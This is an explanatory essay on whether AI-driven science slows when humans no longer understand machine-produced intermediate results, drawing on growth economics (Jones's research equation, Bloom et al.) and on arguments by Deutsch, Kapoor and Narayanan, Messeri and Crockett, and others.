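# Does AI-driven science stall when humans no longer understand the intermediate results?

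## The question, and how research builds on earlier research

Later researchers use most scientific findings to produce further findings. Suppose that an AI system proves a mathematical inequality, A. Another system uses A to prove B, a theorem about how quickly a certain kind of calculation settles on an answer. A third uses B to derive C, a method for drawing up railway timetables. A computer program checks every step of both proofs and finds no error, but no human reads them. A railway's engineers test C on a year of old traffic data, get fewer delays than with their own timetable, and adopt it.

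C works, and would keep working even if the proofs of A and B were lost. The difficulty comes with the next result, D. Perhaps the engineers want to extend C to freight trains, but one of the assumptions behind B fails for them. A person who knew why B holds might notice this at once and see a way around it. A machine might notice it too. It is also possible that nobody thinks of D, because it is the sort of idea that occurs to people who have spent a month studying A. The question is whether science slows down once many of its chains of results are like this one.

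For most of the history of computing, the example of A, B and C would have been contrived. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) recounts that early discovery programs such as BACON, which looked for simple numerical laws, ran on rules that human scientists had written for them. Jedlička argues that current systems can leave the scientist with little more to do than set the objective, prompt the system and supervise it. He mainly means teams of research agents, which are AI systems that carry out steps such as proposing, testing and writing up by themselves. A scientist who only supervises can easily never look at the intermediate steps. Jedlička also lists "epistemic opacity" among the shortcomings of these systems. In mathematics, the large releases of machine-written proofs in 2026 have brought the example close to ordinary practice.

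### Verified, understood and unread results

An intermediate result is a finding used mainly as an input to later research. It may be a lemma (a small theorem used to prove a larger one), a measured protein structure or a working laboratory method. A and B are intermediate results, and C becomes one once somebody designs a further method based on it.

A result is verified once it has passed a check that its field accepts. The check is usually replication in experimental science and a trial in medicine. Mathematicians use peer review and, increasingly, formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. None of these checks requires that anyone can explain the result. For example, a trial can establish that a drug lowers mortality even if the drug's mechanism remains unclear.

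An understood result is a verified result that some people, perhaps only a dozen specialists, can explain, criticise and extend to new cases. Black-box use means relying on a conclusion without knowing why it holds, as when a biologist runs a standard statistical test without being able to derive it. Science would be impossible without a great deal of black-box use. The biologist can still ask a statistician why the test works. An unread result is one that no human has worked through, so there is no one to ask, even if machines have checked it and used it many times.

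People have to read a result to understand it, but reading it is often not enough. A patient mathematician can follow every line of a long calculation and still have no idea why it comes out as it does. So there are some verified results that people have read but nobody understands.

### Three meanings of "stall", and three positions

People who say that science will stall may mean that new verified results, such as theorems, structures and replicated effects, will arrive more slowly. They may mean that progress in applications such as timetables, drugs and materials will slow or stop, even if papers keep appearing. Or they may mean that human understanding will stop growing. These can happen separately. If a railway adopts a better timetable every year based on new theorems that no one reads, results and applications keep advancing, but human understanding of railway scheduling does not.

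According to the view that progress stalls, new research depends on people who know why earlier results hold, because they use that knowledge to find the next question and to notice when they are applying a method beyond its limits. On this view, as unread results come to make up most of what science has found, new verified results appear more slowly, and applications then slow down too.

According to the view that machines can continue research alone, a later result needs the earlier one to be correct and easy to find, and neither condition requires a human reader. AI systems can then keep building on one another's work as long as they have computing power, experimental data and reliable checks.

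Others expect verified results and applications to keep growing while people understand a shrinking share of them. Philosophers differ on whether this would be a failure of science, because they have different accounts of scientific progress.

Much of the disagreement between these positions is about what it means for one result to build on another. Economists have a fairly exact way of writing this down, though they devised it for a different purpose.

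### Standing on shoulders

In a letter to Robert Hooke in the 1670s, Isaac Newton wrote that if he had seen further, it was by standing on the shoulders of giants. The image, which was already old, implies that earlier discoveries make later ones easier. This is an empirical claim, which may be false or true to varying degrees.

The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, gave the claim a parameter. Several growth models of the time implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster, and Jones argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted them. He altered a model by Paul Romer so that the rate of discovery could depend on the existing stock of ideas in any of several ways. The research equation is

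dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, and dA/dt is the rate at which researchers add to it. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive research is in general. The exponent λ allows for duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as much. If λ is 0.5, twice as many find only about 41 per cent more, because some of them chase the same discovery. (Unread results could plausibly make this worse, since a researcher who does not know that a machine has already found something may spend a year finding it again.)

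Newton's claim holds when the exponent φ is above 0, so that each researcher finds more as the stock of knowledge grows. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, calls this case "standing on shoulders". For φ below 0, he compares research to fishing in a pond with only a hundred fish, where every catch makes the next one harder. People may likewise find the most obvious ideas first, which is called the fishing-out effect. When φ is 0, the two effects cancel, and the amount each researcher finds doesn't depend on how much is already known.

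Hold the number of researchers fixed and the cases separate clearly:

- At φ = 1, which is Romer's assumption, the stock grows by a constant percentage for ever.
- With φ between 0 and 1, yearly output keeps rising, but the stock grows by a smaller percentage each year.
- At φ = 0 output stays the same every year.
- With φ below 0, output falls every year. At φ = −2, a doubling of the stock cuts each researcher's output to a quarter.

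Even at φ = −2 the stock never stops growing. It creeps upward ever more slowly, with no ceiling. The fishing-out effect in this form is therefore milder than the pond suggests, since a real pond can be empty. (Above φ = 1 the mathematics runs the other way and the stock becomes infinite at a finite date, and Jones restricts himself to values below 1.)

For φ below 1, steady exponential growth requires a growing number of researchers, L. In the long run the stock of ideas, A, grows at λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of L. Economists who write about AI therefore usually model its effect through L. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, notes that growth could speed up if machines replace people in producing ideas, because L would then no longer depend on how many people are born and trained. The dispute over unread results is about A.

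### What the estimates of φ measure

The best-known evidence on φ comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), a working paper that compares research effort with what it yields. For the United States as a whole, the paper measures yield by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the quantities of labour and capital do not account for. Economists commonly read this growth as a sign of better ideas. The paper measures effort by dividing spending on research and similar work by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives an "effective number of researchers".

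Since the 1930s, research effort has risen by a factor of 23, while productivity growth has dropped by somewhat less than half. Growth per researcher has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. The version that Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) published under the same title uses the computer chip as its standard example. Doubling the density of transistors takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) repeated the analysis with three decades of data on firms in China and Germany and found the same kind of decline.

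Bloom and colleagues measure how fast research productivity falls as the stock rises, and they call the exponent β, which equals 1 − φ. Productivity in the whole economy grows by roughly 1.5 per cent a year while research productivity falls by about 5 per cent, so β is somewhat above 3. Assuming λ is 1, Jones rounds β to 3, which gives a φ of −2.

This figure is uncertain. The working paper's table gives a β of 3.4, and hence a φ of −2.4. *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reports that using other wage series to convert spending into researchers gives a β of 2.5 or 2.6, and hence a φ of about −1.5. The assumption about duplication, λ, matters more. With λ at 0.5 instead of 1, the same growth rates imply a φ of only about −0.5, and with λ below a third, φ would be positive. For the economy as a whole, fishing-out seems to outweigh standing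 on shoulders, unless researchers duplicate one another's work on a very large scale.

β varies widely between fields. For chip density, Bloom and colleagues find a β of only 0.2, which makes φ about 0.8. Earlier research made each added unit of density easier to achieve than the last, but each doubling requires more units, so the effort needed for a doubling still rose. Corn yields are at the other end of the range, with a β between 4.5 and 7.2. In cancer research, the years of life saved per 100,000 people by each clinical trial rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight to just over one by 2006. Bloom and colleagues infer that ideas in some areas may become easier to find before they become harder.

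These estimates have two limits for the present question. The more obvious one is that A measures productivity, not the number of results. Bloom and colleagues admit that the units of ideas are troublesome, and say a more accurate title would have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" A thousand new lemmas that never affect any product would leave A unchanged, so a φ of −2 gives no information about whether one lemma makes the next easier to prove.

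The data are also limited because they come from decades in which people did the research. Whoever found a result generally understood it, at least in part, and taught it to students. Because the stock of verified results and the stock of understood results always grew together, no statistical method can separate their effects on later research.

Bloom and colleagues cite a 2009 paper in which the economist Benjamin Jones showed that inventors were obtaining their first patents at a later age and working in larger teams. He argued that people must learn more and more before they can contribute anything new. If he is right, part of the measured decline in research productivity comes from the growing effort people need to understand earlier work. A machine that can use a result without years of study would avoid that effort, provided that it can use the result as well as someone who has done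 the studying.

### New ideas as combinations of old ones

The research equation includes a number for the benefit of past ideas but doesn't show how that benefit arises. Martin Weitzman proposed an explanation in 1998, which is that new ideas are recombinations of old ones. On this account, a new crop variety comes from crossing existing varieties, and a theorem may come from applying a technique from one branch of mathematics to a problem in another.

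The number of possible combinations of ideas grows much faster than the number of ideas. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs and two hundred form 19,900, so doubling the ideas roughly quadruples the pairs. With longer combinations, there are soon too many to try. Jones considers the number of ways to order twenty objects, which could be twenty steps in assembling a chip. Someone who had tried one ordering every second since the universe began would have tried less than a fifth of them by now. On this arithmetic, researchers will never run out of combinations to try.

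Most combinations are worthless, however. According to Jones, the economist George Akerlof reportedly responded to such a calculation by asking how many of the combinations are like chicken ice cream. In this view, discovery is limited by the ability to pick out the few good combinations from the many bad ones, and the dispute about human understanding can be restated in those terms. Someone who knows why a technique works has some idea of where else it might work, while someone who knows only that it works must guess, try everything, or leave the search to a machine.

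Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, build their model on this kind of search. They treat AI as a tool for predicting which combinations are promising, and they split research into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, designing tests and carrying them out. In their model, the productivity of science is the product of the productivity of each stage, so one slow stage holds back the total however fast the others become. They openly assume that human judgement will remain indispensable in at least some stages for about the next ten years. By judgement they mean, roughly, a grasp of what matters and of what might cause what, and they expect it to count most where data are sparse. Those who think machines can carry on alone are largely disputing the assumption that human judgement will remain indispensable.

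### Which stock is A?

Agrawal and colleagues use a research equation of the same family, with φ and λ both equal to 1. They describe A as the "existing knowledge (or implemented idea) stock", but existing knowledge and implemented ideas can differ. In the railway example, C is certainly an implemented idea. It is less certain whether B is part of existing knowledge when no person knows it, though this has never mattered for most purposes in economics.

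*Growth and Ideas* contains support for either reading. Jones defines ideas there as instructions or recipes that one could write down as a string of zeros and ones. They are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea takes nothing from anyone else's. An unopened proof on a server fits this definition. Any number of machines can use it at once, so it belongs in A.

Jones considers a chip design that a team of scientists has to learn before a factory can use it. Learning the design turns the idea into human capital, which is rival because a scientist can't work on two projects at the same time. If someone has to learn every result before anyone can build on it, further research can use only the results that people have learned. The number of those results grows only as fast as people learn, however fast machines add new ones.

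So A may stand for all verified results or only for those that humans understand, and the equation is consistent with both readings. People who expect a stall need the second reading, at least for some kinds of research, while people who think machines can go on alone need the first.

The difference also affects the two tendencies in φ, possibly unequally. The standing-on-shoulders effect requires researchers to be able to use earlier results, which may or may not require understanding them. The fishing-out effect has no such requirement, because a problem that a machine has solved is no longer left to solve, whether or not a human has looked at the result. If people remained the only ones able to use earlier results well, machine discoveries would use up the easy problems and give little help with the hard ones.

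Some economists have begun to model human knowledge as a separate stock. In a 2026 model by Daron Acemoglu and two co-authors, people who study a problem for their own purposes also add to what their community knows. Accurate AI advice gives them less reason to study. *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, a series of blog posts, reports that in this model the shared stock shrinks to nothing once the advice passes a certain accuracy. The model is about decisions in general and does not settle how research depends on the shared stock, but it does allow human knowledge to shrink while machines improve.

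### A worked example with two stocks

The following example, which is the author's own, uses invented numbers only to show how the assumptions work and how much depends on the choice of stock.

In this example, a field starts with 100 results, all verified and understood. A fixed number of researchers and machines produce new results at a yearly rate of 10 times the square root of the number of results they can draw on. This is the research equation with φ at 0.5, a moderate standing-on-shoulders effect. The estimate of −2 doesn't apply here because it refers to productivity, while the example counts results. The initial rate is 10 × √100, or 100 results a year. The field runs for ten years, and new results join the stock continuously.

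If research draws on all verified results, read or unread, then each new result speeds up research, which produces more results. With this formula, the number of results grows from 100 to 3,600 in ten years, because its square root rises by exactly 5 each year, from 10 to 60. By then the field produces 600 results a year.

Now suppose that research draws only on understood results, and that people absorb 20 new ones a year. After ten years they understand 300, and output has risen to 10 times the square root of 300, or about 173 results a year. The total number of results is about 1,500, so about 1,200 correct results do no harm but contribute nothing to further research, because nobody understands them.

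If people absorb no new results, the usable stock stays at the original 100. Output stays at 100 a year even though human understanding has stopped growing, and the total reaches 1,100 after ten years.

In the cases so far, machines could keep deriving new results from the original 100 without running out. In the last case, they can reach only 1,000 more from those 100, and output falls in proportion to the number still left. After ten years, the total is about 730 and output has fallen to about 37 a year.

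Running the same four cases for fifty years makes the differences in shape plainer:

| What research can draw on | Total after 10 years | Yearly output then | Total after 50 years | Yearly output then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All verified results | 3,600 | 600 | 67,600 | 2,600 |
| Understood results, people absorb 20 a year | about 1,500 | 173 | about 11,900 | 332 |
| The original 100 only | 1,100 | 100 | 5,100 | 100 |
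| The original 100 only, with 1,000 further results in reach | about 730 | about 37 | about 1,090 | less than 1 |

When people don't understand the results, research first loses its acceleration. If all verified results count, output rises by 50 every year. If people have to absorb results first, it rises by about 10 in the first year and by about 6 in the tenth, and if they absorb none, it does not rise. An observer inside the field might not notice the loss, because the field would still produce at least as many correct results as before. The loss is visible only in comparison with a field in which every result counted, and nobody has seen such a field.

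Faster human learning recovers part of the difference. If people absorbed 100 results a year instead of 20, the ten-year total would be about 2,470, still well short of 3,600. If human understanding contributes even a little to research, results keep coming when understanding falls behind, but there are fewer of them than there might have been.

Progress ends only in the last case, because the old base can yield only so many results and lack of understanding keeps the field on that base. It is hard to say how close real fields are to such a limit. A hundred results form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, far more than the 1,000 further results that the example allows, but nobody knows what share of these combinations is useful. In a field with a rich base, machines could work for a very long time on what people understood at the start. They might exhaust a narrow base in a few years, and further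 progress would then depend on whether they could use the results that no one had read.

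## The case that progress stalls without human understanding

People who expect a stall give several different reasons why research should depend on human understanding, often mixed together in one essay. Four of these reasons deserve separate treatment, because they have different weak points and do not all predict the same kind of stall. (The historian Joel Mokyr's argument that techniques stop improving when nobody knows why they work is closely related, but it rests on the industrial past.)

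### Why perfect prediction would not be enough

In *The Theory of Everything*, the opening chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, the physicist David Deutsch (1996) imagines that an extraterrestrial scientist has given humanity an "oracle" that predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but explains nothing. Deutsch uses the story to argue against instrumentalism, the view that a scientific theory is only a tool for making predictions. If instrumentalists were right, people who owned the oracle would need theories only for entertainment.

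Deutsch then asks how anyone would use the oracle to build an interstellar spaceship. Engineers could describe a design and have the oracle predict how a test flight would go, but it could not supply the design. If it predicted an explosion on take-off, the engineers would have to find the cause and the remedy themselves, which would require knowing how the ship was supposed to work. Similarly, researchers would need a theory and a test for it before they had anything to ask the oracle. The oracle would therefore replace laboratories and test pilots, but not theories. Deutsch adds that the physical world is already such an oracle, since it gives the result of any experiment people manage to carry out but never explains it.

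Explanations also save scientists from testing every theory, which is one answer to Akerlof's problem of chicken ice cream. Deutsch's example is the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. Anyone could test it, but nobody bothers, because it doesn't explain how grass would do this. There are infinitely many such theories. Deutsch argues that scientists reject most theories for explaining badly and test only the few that promise to explain something better.

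The machine-proved theorem B in the railway example resembles one of the oracle's answers. An engineer can find out whether B covers a particular case, but only if she thinks to ask. If Deutsch is right, correct but unexplained results answer researchers' questions without leading them to new ones. New results would then come more slowly once researchers had worked through the questions they already had.

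He makes a partial exception for weather forecasting, where an oracle that only made predictions might be almost as good as a theory if its forecasts were complete and perfect. Real forecasts are incomplete and imperfect, so it helps to know the reasons behind them. For example, a forecast of wind calls for more precautions if the cause is a distant hurricane than if it is a nearby area of high pressure.

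The best reply is that the oracle answers questions but never proposes anything. A research agent could generate thousands of spaceship designs, test each one against the oracle and vary the ones that did best. It might reach a working ship that nobody could explain, much as natural selection produced eyes without any knowledge of optics. Deutsch's supporters can answer that blind search is hopeless with so many possible designs, and that natural selection took hundreds of millions of years. The agent would need some sense of which changes were promising. But a machine might acquire that sense from experience, and it is unclear whether the sense would have to amount to an explanation.

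### More papers without more progress

*Could AI slow science?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) begins with a trend that predates AI agents. The rate at which scientists publish papers rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, and the seven largest national funders quadrupled their spending on research and development between 2000 and 2021, but by the available measures, progress stayed constant or slowed. Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, call this the production-progress paradox.

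Their evidence includes the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found, along with several measures that don't depend on economic growth:

- Park and colleagues count a paper as disruptive if the later papers that cite it tend not to cite its sources as well. Disruptive papers make up a shrinking share of the total, though the number of breakthroughs has stayed roughly constant.
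- Milojević counted the different phrases in the titles of papers, as a rough measure of how many ideas science covers. The count rose until the early 2000s and then stagnated.
- Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. The scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, despite the vast growth in funding and staff.
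- Matt Clancy looked at how recent the prizewinning work was. In 1970 about 90 per cent of it had appeared in the preceding 20 years, and by 2015 about half.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge weaknesses in these measures. Changing citation habits could explain the decline in disruption, and the disruption measure does not count AlphaFold, the protein-structure system behind a 2024 Nobel Prize, as disruptive. Prize committees may also be taking longer to recognise good work. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the decline relative to money and people very clear, and the overall pace less clear. If the number of breakthroughs a year is constant, each one takes more money and people than before, but science has not stalled in the sense of producing fewer of them.

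Kapoor and Narayanan think the usual explanation for this, the fishing-out effect, accounts for little of it, because new fields such as molecular biology and computer science keep bringing new easy problems. They give more weight to the possibility that the overproduction of papers is the cause. Scientists can read only so many papers a year, so when far more appear, they fall back on well-known work and easily miss unfamiliar ideas. Researchers learn to stay close to the established literature, especially as universities reward them for publishing more papers. AI makes papers easier to produce, which strengthens each of these effects.

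AI appears to be increasing the number of papers researchers produce. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in *Science* in which researchers who adopted large language models went on to post a third to a half more papers. The figure does not measure the papers' quality. According to *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), publishers now face bottlenecks because people must rigorously check AI-generated papers, which makes publishing slower and more expensive.

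Errors could do further damage. In *Response to ASAP Request for Information*, a letter to two US senators, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) explain that training a model on the data later used to test it makes it look more accurate than it is. This is one of the mistakes in the use of machine learning that they had earlier collected from more than 600 papers in 30 fields. They also cite a review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, none of which had led to a clinically useful tool. Researchers who build on work like this lose the time they put into it.

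In the essay's section on human understanding, Kapoor and Narayanan separately argue that solving problems and writing papers is a "ritual" that leads to the real goal of understanding. Institutions reward the solutions, which used to work because people could seldom solve a problem without understanding it. If an AI system supplies the solution, the researcher still gets the reward but may learn nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that a field could then lose the ability to train newcomers, correct its results, form new theories and find interesting problems. Their main illustration is the mathematician William Thurston's account of how researchers left his field after he had proved its leading theorems. They accept that pure mathematics is an extreme case, since understanding is its whole purpose, and that in weather forecasting or materials synthesis the practical outcome may be what matters.

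Part of this argument is true by definition. In their essay, Kapoor and Narayanan write that genuine progress results from breakthroughs in understanding. If progress means that people understand more, then a science full of unread results has stalled even if it keeps producing new cures. The argument also claims that a field whose members understand less will discover less, which could turn out to be false. Kapoor and Narayanan support this claim with Thurston's case and some indirect statistics, but they don't measure the effect directly.

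A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where someone reposted the essay, objected that it does not rebut the AI companies that promise a century of progress in a decade, because they are talking about future systems and the essay is about systems like the language models of July 2025. The objection has gained some force since then. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought of applying there. The model solved a well-known open problem, so the result is hard to dismiss as more production without progress. But it does not remove the problem of crowded attention, which depends on how many papers people have to sort through, whether humans or AI wrote them.

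### Wrong theories that last, and people who overrate what they know

Kapoor and Narayanan also give an example from astronomy. For centuries, astronomers predicted the motions of the planets from a model with the Earth at the centre. When the predictions failed, they added epicycles, small circles on top of the larger ones, and the model became accurate again. According to their essay, the Sun-centred model was only about as accurate, and it won because it gave a simpler explanation. AI could similarly let scientists in many fields get good predictions from false theories, which would give them less reason to look for true ones. In one experiment that the essay cites, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 10 million planetary orbits. It became excellent at predicting orbits without learning the law of gravity.

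They might also fail to notice that anything was missing. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) cite experiments in which people misjudged their own knowledge. Online participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, without any basis. People who look up explanations on the internet also overestimate what they know, as do students who answer test questions with AI assistance. Messeri and Crockett expect scientists using AI tools to make the same mistake, which they call an illusion of explanatory depth. A researcher whose model predicts a phenomenon with 97 per cent accuracy, for example, may believe that she understands it.

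They also describe mistakes that a whole field can make. In farming, a monoculture is a single crop grown alone, which is efficient but vulnerable to any pest that eats that crop. A science becomes a monoculture when one way of working crowds out the others because it is cheaper or more prestigious. When online studies became popular in social science, for example, questionnaires spread at the expense of observing behaviour because they are easy to put online. With AI tools, researchers might drift towards questions the tools can handle and come to believe there are no others. They may also treat a tool as neutral when it carries the assumptions of its developers and training data. Shared errors like these are hard to find when everyone works the same way.

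The paper warns of this damage but does not measure any of it in working science, and the history of astronomy only partly supports its argument. The astronomers who used epicycles understood their model thoroughly and could draw every circle by hand, yet the Earth-centred picture lasted for some fourteen centuries. Their understanding did not protect them from a wrong framework, and it may have made them more attached to it. Accuracy also mattered eventually. Johannes Kepler gave up circular orbits because his best circular model missed Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. A machine that predicted well and accurately reported its small errors might have shortened the process.

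In Messeri and Crockett's view, better AI would not obviously help, because the risks come from how people trust the tools and may grow as the tools become more convincing. This seems right for the illusions, since people rarely check a source that has always been correct. It is less certain for monocultures, because a cheap and flexible tool might let researchers pursue questions that were once too expensive. Whether they would do so depends largely on what their institutions reward.

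### New concepts and the struggle with results

Before the theory of plate tectonics, geologists tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that no number of papers in the old framework would have led to the same advance, because geologists could not yet ask the right questions. On this view, new concepts come from people who have worked on a problem for a long time and noticed where the existing ideas fit badly. Someone who receives a finished answer skips that experience, including the failed attempts that might have suggested a better idea. Research can then continue with the old concepts until they produce nothing new, as in the last row of the table in the previous section.

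Jeannot, of the French computing institute Inria, writes in the spirit of the Leiden Declaration, a 2026 text on AI and mathematics, and adds an argument about training. Doctoral students learn from their supervisors which questions are worth asking and when to distrust a result, and much of this is impossible to write down. If an AI system does in hours what takes a student three years, universities have a reason to hire fewer students. Jeannot expects output to rise at first, but he expects the number of trained scientists to fall later, until too few people can evaluate and correct the AI systems. His prediction is hard to test soon because rising output in the early years would not be evidence against it.

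Jeannot compares the outcome to chess, where even grandmasters cannot always explain a move by the strongest programs but trust it because the programs win. When people can follow a theory, they can spot errors, form hypotheses by analogy and connect disciplines. If theories are opaque, he suggests, people might need AI to explain them as well as produce them.

The obvious reply is that people can still work to understand a result after a machine has found it. Astronomers had tables of planetary positions long before they had a theory of gravity, and the tables gave theorists something to explain. A surprising machine result might start a new line of thought in the same way, if somebody has the time and incentive to study it. AI systems also fail, often many times, and could in principle learn from those failures what a person would.

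### What 41 million papers show about AI and the range of topics

The largest body of evidence on whether AI changes what scientists study comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model trained for the task used each paper's title and abstract to classify whether the research had used AI. Its classifications agreed well with those of human experts, scoring 0.875 where 1 is perfect. It identified 310,957 AI papers, 0.75 per cent of the total.

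The researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. These numbers depend heavily on method. In their June 2025 letter to the senators, Kapoor and Narayanan quoted an earlier version of the same study, in which AI users published only 67 per cent more papers but became leaders four years sooner.

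To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew random batches of AI papers and of other papers, found the centre of each batch and measured the distance to the paper farthest from it. The median distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for AI papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of about 200 subfields. The amount of available data explained where researchers used AI, but the popularity of a topic and its funding did not.

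According to the paper's summary, AI shrinks the range of topics that scientists study, but the 4.63 per cent figure compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Adding a small, clustered group of papers to a large body of work cannot reduce the range of topics it covers. Science would narrow only if AI research replaced other research. That may well happen, given the career rewards, but the figure does not measure replacement.

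Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cite one another 22 per cent less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They describe this as "lonely crowds" around popular topics, in which groups are more likely to duplicate work because they are unaware of each other. More duplication would lower λ, the exponent for duplication in the research equation. However, although AI papers start from a narrower set of problems, the later work that grows out of a single AI paper covers 3.46 per cent more ground than the work that grows out of a non-AI paper.

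The evidence for Jeannot's worry about training is mixed. Teams that used AI averaged about two junior scientists, compared with almost three in other teams, while the number of senior scientists differed much less. But the junior scientists who used AI were more likely to become project leaders.

The study's strongest evidence concerns AI as a tool for analysing existing data, which is how many scientists still use it. The most common methods in the sample include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which find patterns in such data. Use of these tools is associated with research in areas where data are plentiful, but Hao and colleagues cannot fully show that AI caused the differences they found. The period of generative AI begins only in 2023, they call their analysis of it preliminary, and they exclude mathematics. A more capable system that could choose questions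 and order new experiments would be less limited to areas where data already exist. The study also doesn't measure how well anyone understood the results, so it cannot test whether a lack of understanding slows research.

Other work suggests that the effect depends on how researchers use AI. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) scored more than a million papers for creativity, by which they mean novelty together with later citations. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to score in the top tenth. When researchers applied existing AI models, the gain came mostly from combining known elements in unusual ways. New phrases, which Ding and colleagues treat as a sign of new concepts, were more common when researchers had adapted the AI to the problem themselves. This fits the idea that concepts come from working closely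 with a problem, though some of the new phrases may just be names for the modified models. The results are also compatible with AI narrowing the range of subjects scientists study, because thousands of papers can each make an unusual combination and still cluster around the same few subjects.

Theory gives another reason not to extend the pattern to stronger systems. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises two models by the economist Joshua Gans, in which AI fills gaps between things already known. If the AI is weak or moderately good, it makes familiar topics easier to work on, and scientists choose incremental projects. They turn to more novel projects only when the AI is good enough. In the models, this shift can slow growth even as AI makes research more productive, because exploration spreads knowledge more thinly.

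### Does the understanding have to be human?

Deutsch writes about people, but his oracle argument depends on the difference between predicting and explaining. The designer of the spaceship needs an explanation, whether that designer is a human or a machine. Similarly, in the argument about new concepts, somebody or something must notice that the old concepts fit badly. Both arguments imply that new verified results will come more slowly if nothing involved in the research can explain them. Neither shows that a human must do the explaining, unless AI systems can't form explanations and concepts of their own. The experiment with planetary orbits is evidence that one model failed to do so, but it is weak evidence for a permanent limit.

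The arguments about crowded attention and illusions of understanding apply specifically to humans, and they mainly predict lower quality. Kapoor and Narayanan expect more papers of less value, and Messeri and Crockett foresee scientists producing more and understanding less. Verified results would slow down later, if at all, once researchers had wasted enough effort on errors or neglected the questions that mattered. The extent of the slowdown would depend on how quickly the field's checks catch errors. A formal proof checker rejects a faulty proof within minutes or hours, while a flawed medical finding can mislead people for years before a trial exposes it. Monocultures could also occur without people, for instance if thousands of research agents ran on copies of the same model and shared its blind spots.

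None of the four arguments therefore shows by itself that results must come more slowly because humans do not understand them. The case is stronger when people and machines divide the work. If people still choose the questions, an explanation that exists only inside a machine may not affect what the field studies next. An AI system might be able to explain exactly why B fails for freight trains and how to repair it, but if the railway's engineers choose the projects and have never heard of B, they may not think to ask.

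## The case that machines can build on machine results without human readers

If a machine can explain a result well enough to take the next step itself, research may not need a human reader at that point. Defenders of this view can start from how researchers use earlier results. Theorem B in the railway example helps later research only if some researcher, human or machine, can find it among thousands of others, has grounds to trust it, can apply it to a new case and can repair it when an assumption fails.

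Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Results accumulate in a field as long as some researcher can find earlier results, judge which ones to trust, use them in new work and revise them when they fail.
2. None of these abilities requires the researcher to be human.
3. AI systems have these abilities, or soon will, at the level that research demands.
4. AI systems can obtain the computing power, data and checks they need to exercise these abilities on results that no human has read.

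If all four premises are true, unread results can support further results, and the rate of new verified results need not fall when people stop reading them. This does not settle whether human understanding keeps growing. Premises 1 and 2 are claims about what accumulation involves, so people mostly argue about them without new data. Premises 3 and 4 are empirical, and whether they hold may vary by field and by year.

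Those who expect a stall can object that premise 1 leaves out the choice of questions. But an engineer who has never heard of B can ask for fewer freight delays, and a machine may then find that it needs a version of B with a weaker assumption. The engineer still supplies the goal. Whether machines choose good intermediate questions is another empirical matter to add to premise 3.

Scientists have always checked one another's work, but trust in a result may not require a human checker. The writer Jonathan Rauch, whom Agrawal and colleagues cite, holds that a claim counts as knowledge only if the method of checking it gives the same result whoever does the checking. Rauch had human checkers in mind, but his rule doesn't depend on who the checker is, so there is no obvious reason to exclude machines.

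Scientific judgement is harder to hand over to machines because much of it is tacit. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell, which is why programmers could never write a scientist's hunches down as rules. Agrawal and colleagues concede that a system which learns from examples might hold such knowledge in its network without being able to state it, much as a person does. They still expect a gap in judgement to persist, and illustrate it with ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from two or three examples. Their own figures show this gap closing quickly. When a harder second version of the puzzles appeared in 2025, AI systems at first scored in the low single digits. By January 2026 the best had reached 54.2 per cent, close to the 60 per cent baseline for an individual person. Solving puzzles is very different from doing research,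 but anyone who relies on a lasting gap in judgement now needs stronger evidence.

### The burden of knowledge

Human reading is also slow and expensive, and becomes more so as science grows. Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge in his 2009 paper on inventors. People can respond by studying longer or learning a smaller part of their field.

Jones found signs of both in American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. Inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, and the number of inventors per patent rose by about 17 per cent per decade. Inventors also became more specialised, by about 6 per cent per decade on a measure of how rarely they changed fields between patents. In fields with a deeper base of knowledge, inventors were more specialised and worked in larger teams, but their age at first patent was much the same as elsewhere. Apparently,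 people who enter a deep field don't study for much longer than others, but learn a narrower part of it and rely on colleagues for the rest.

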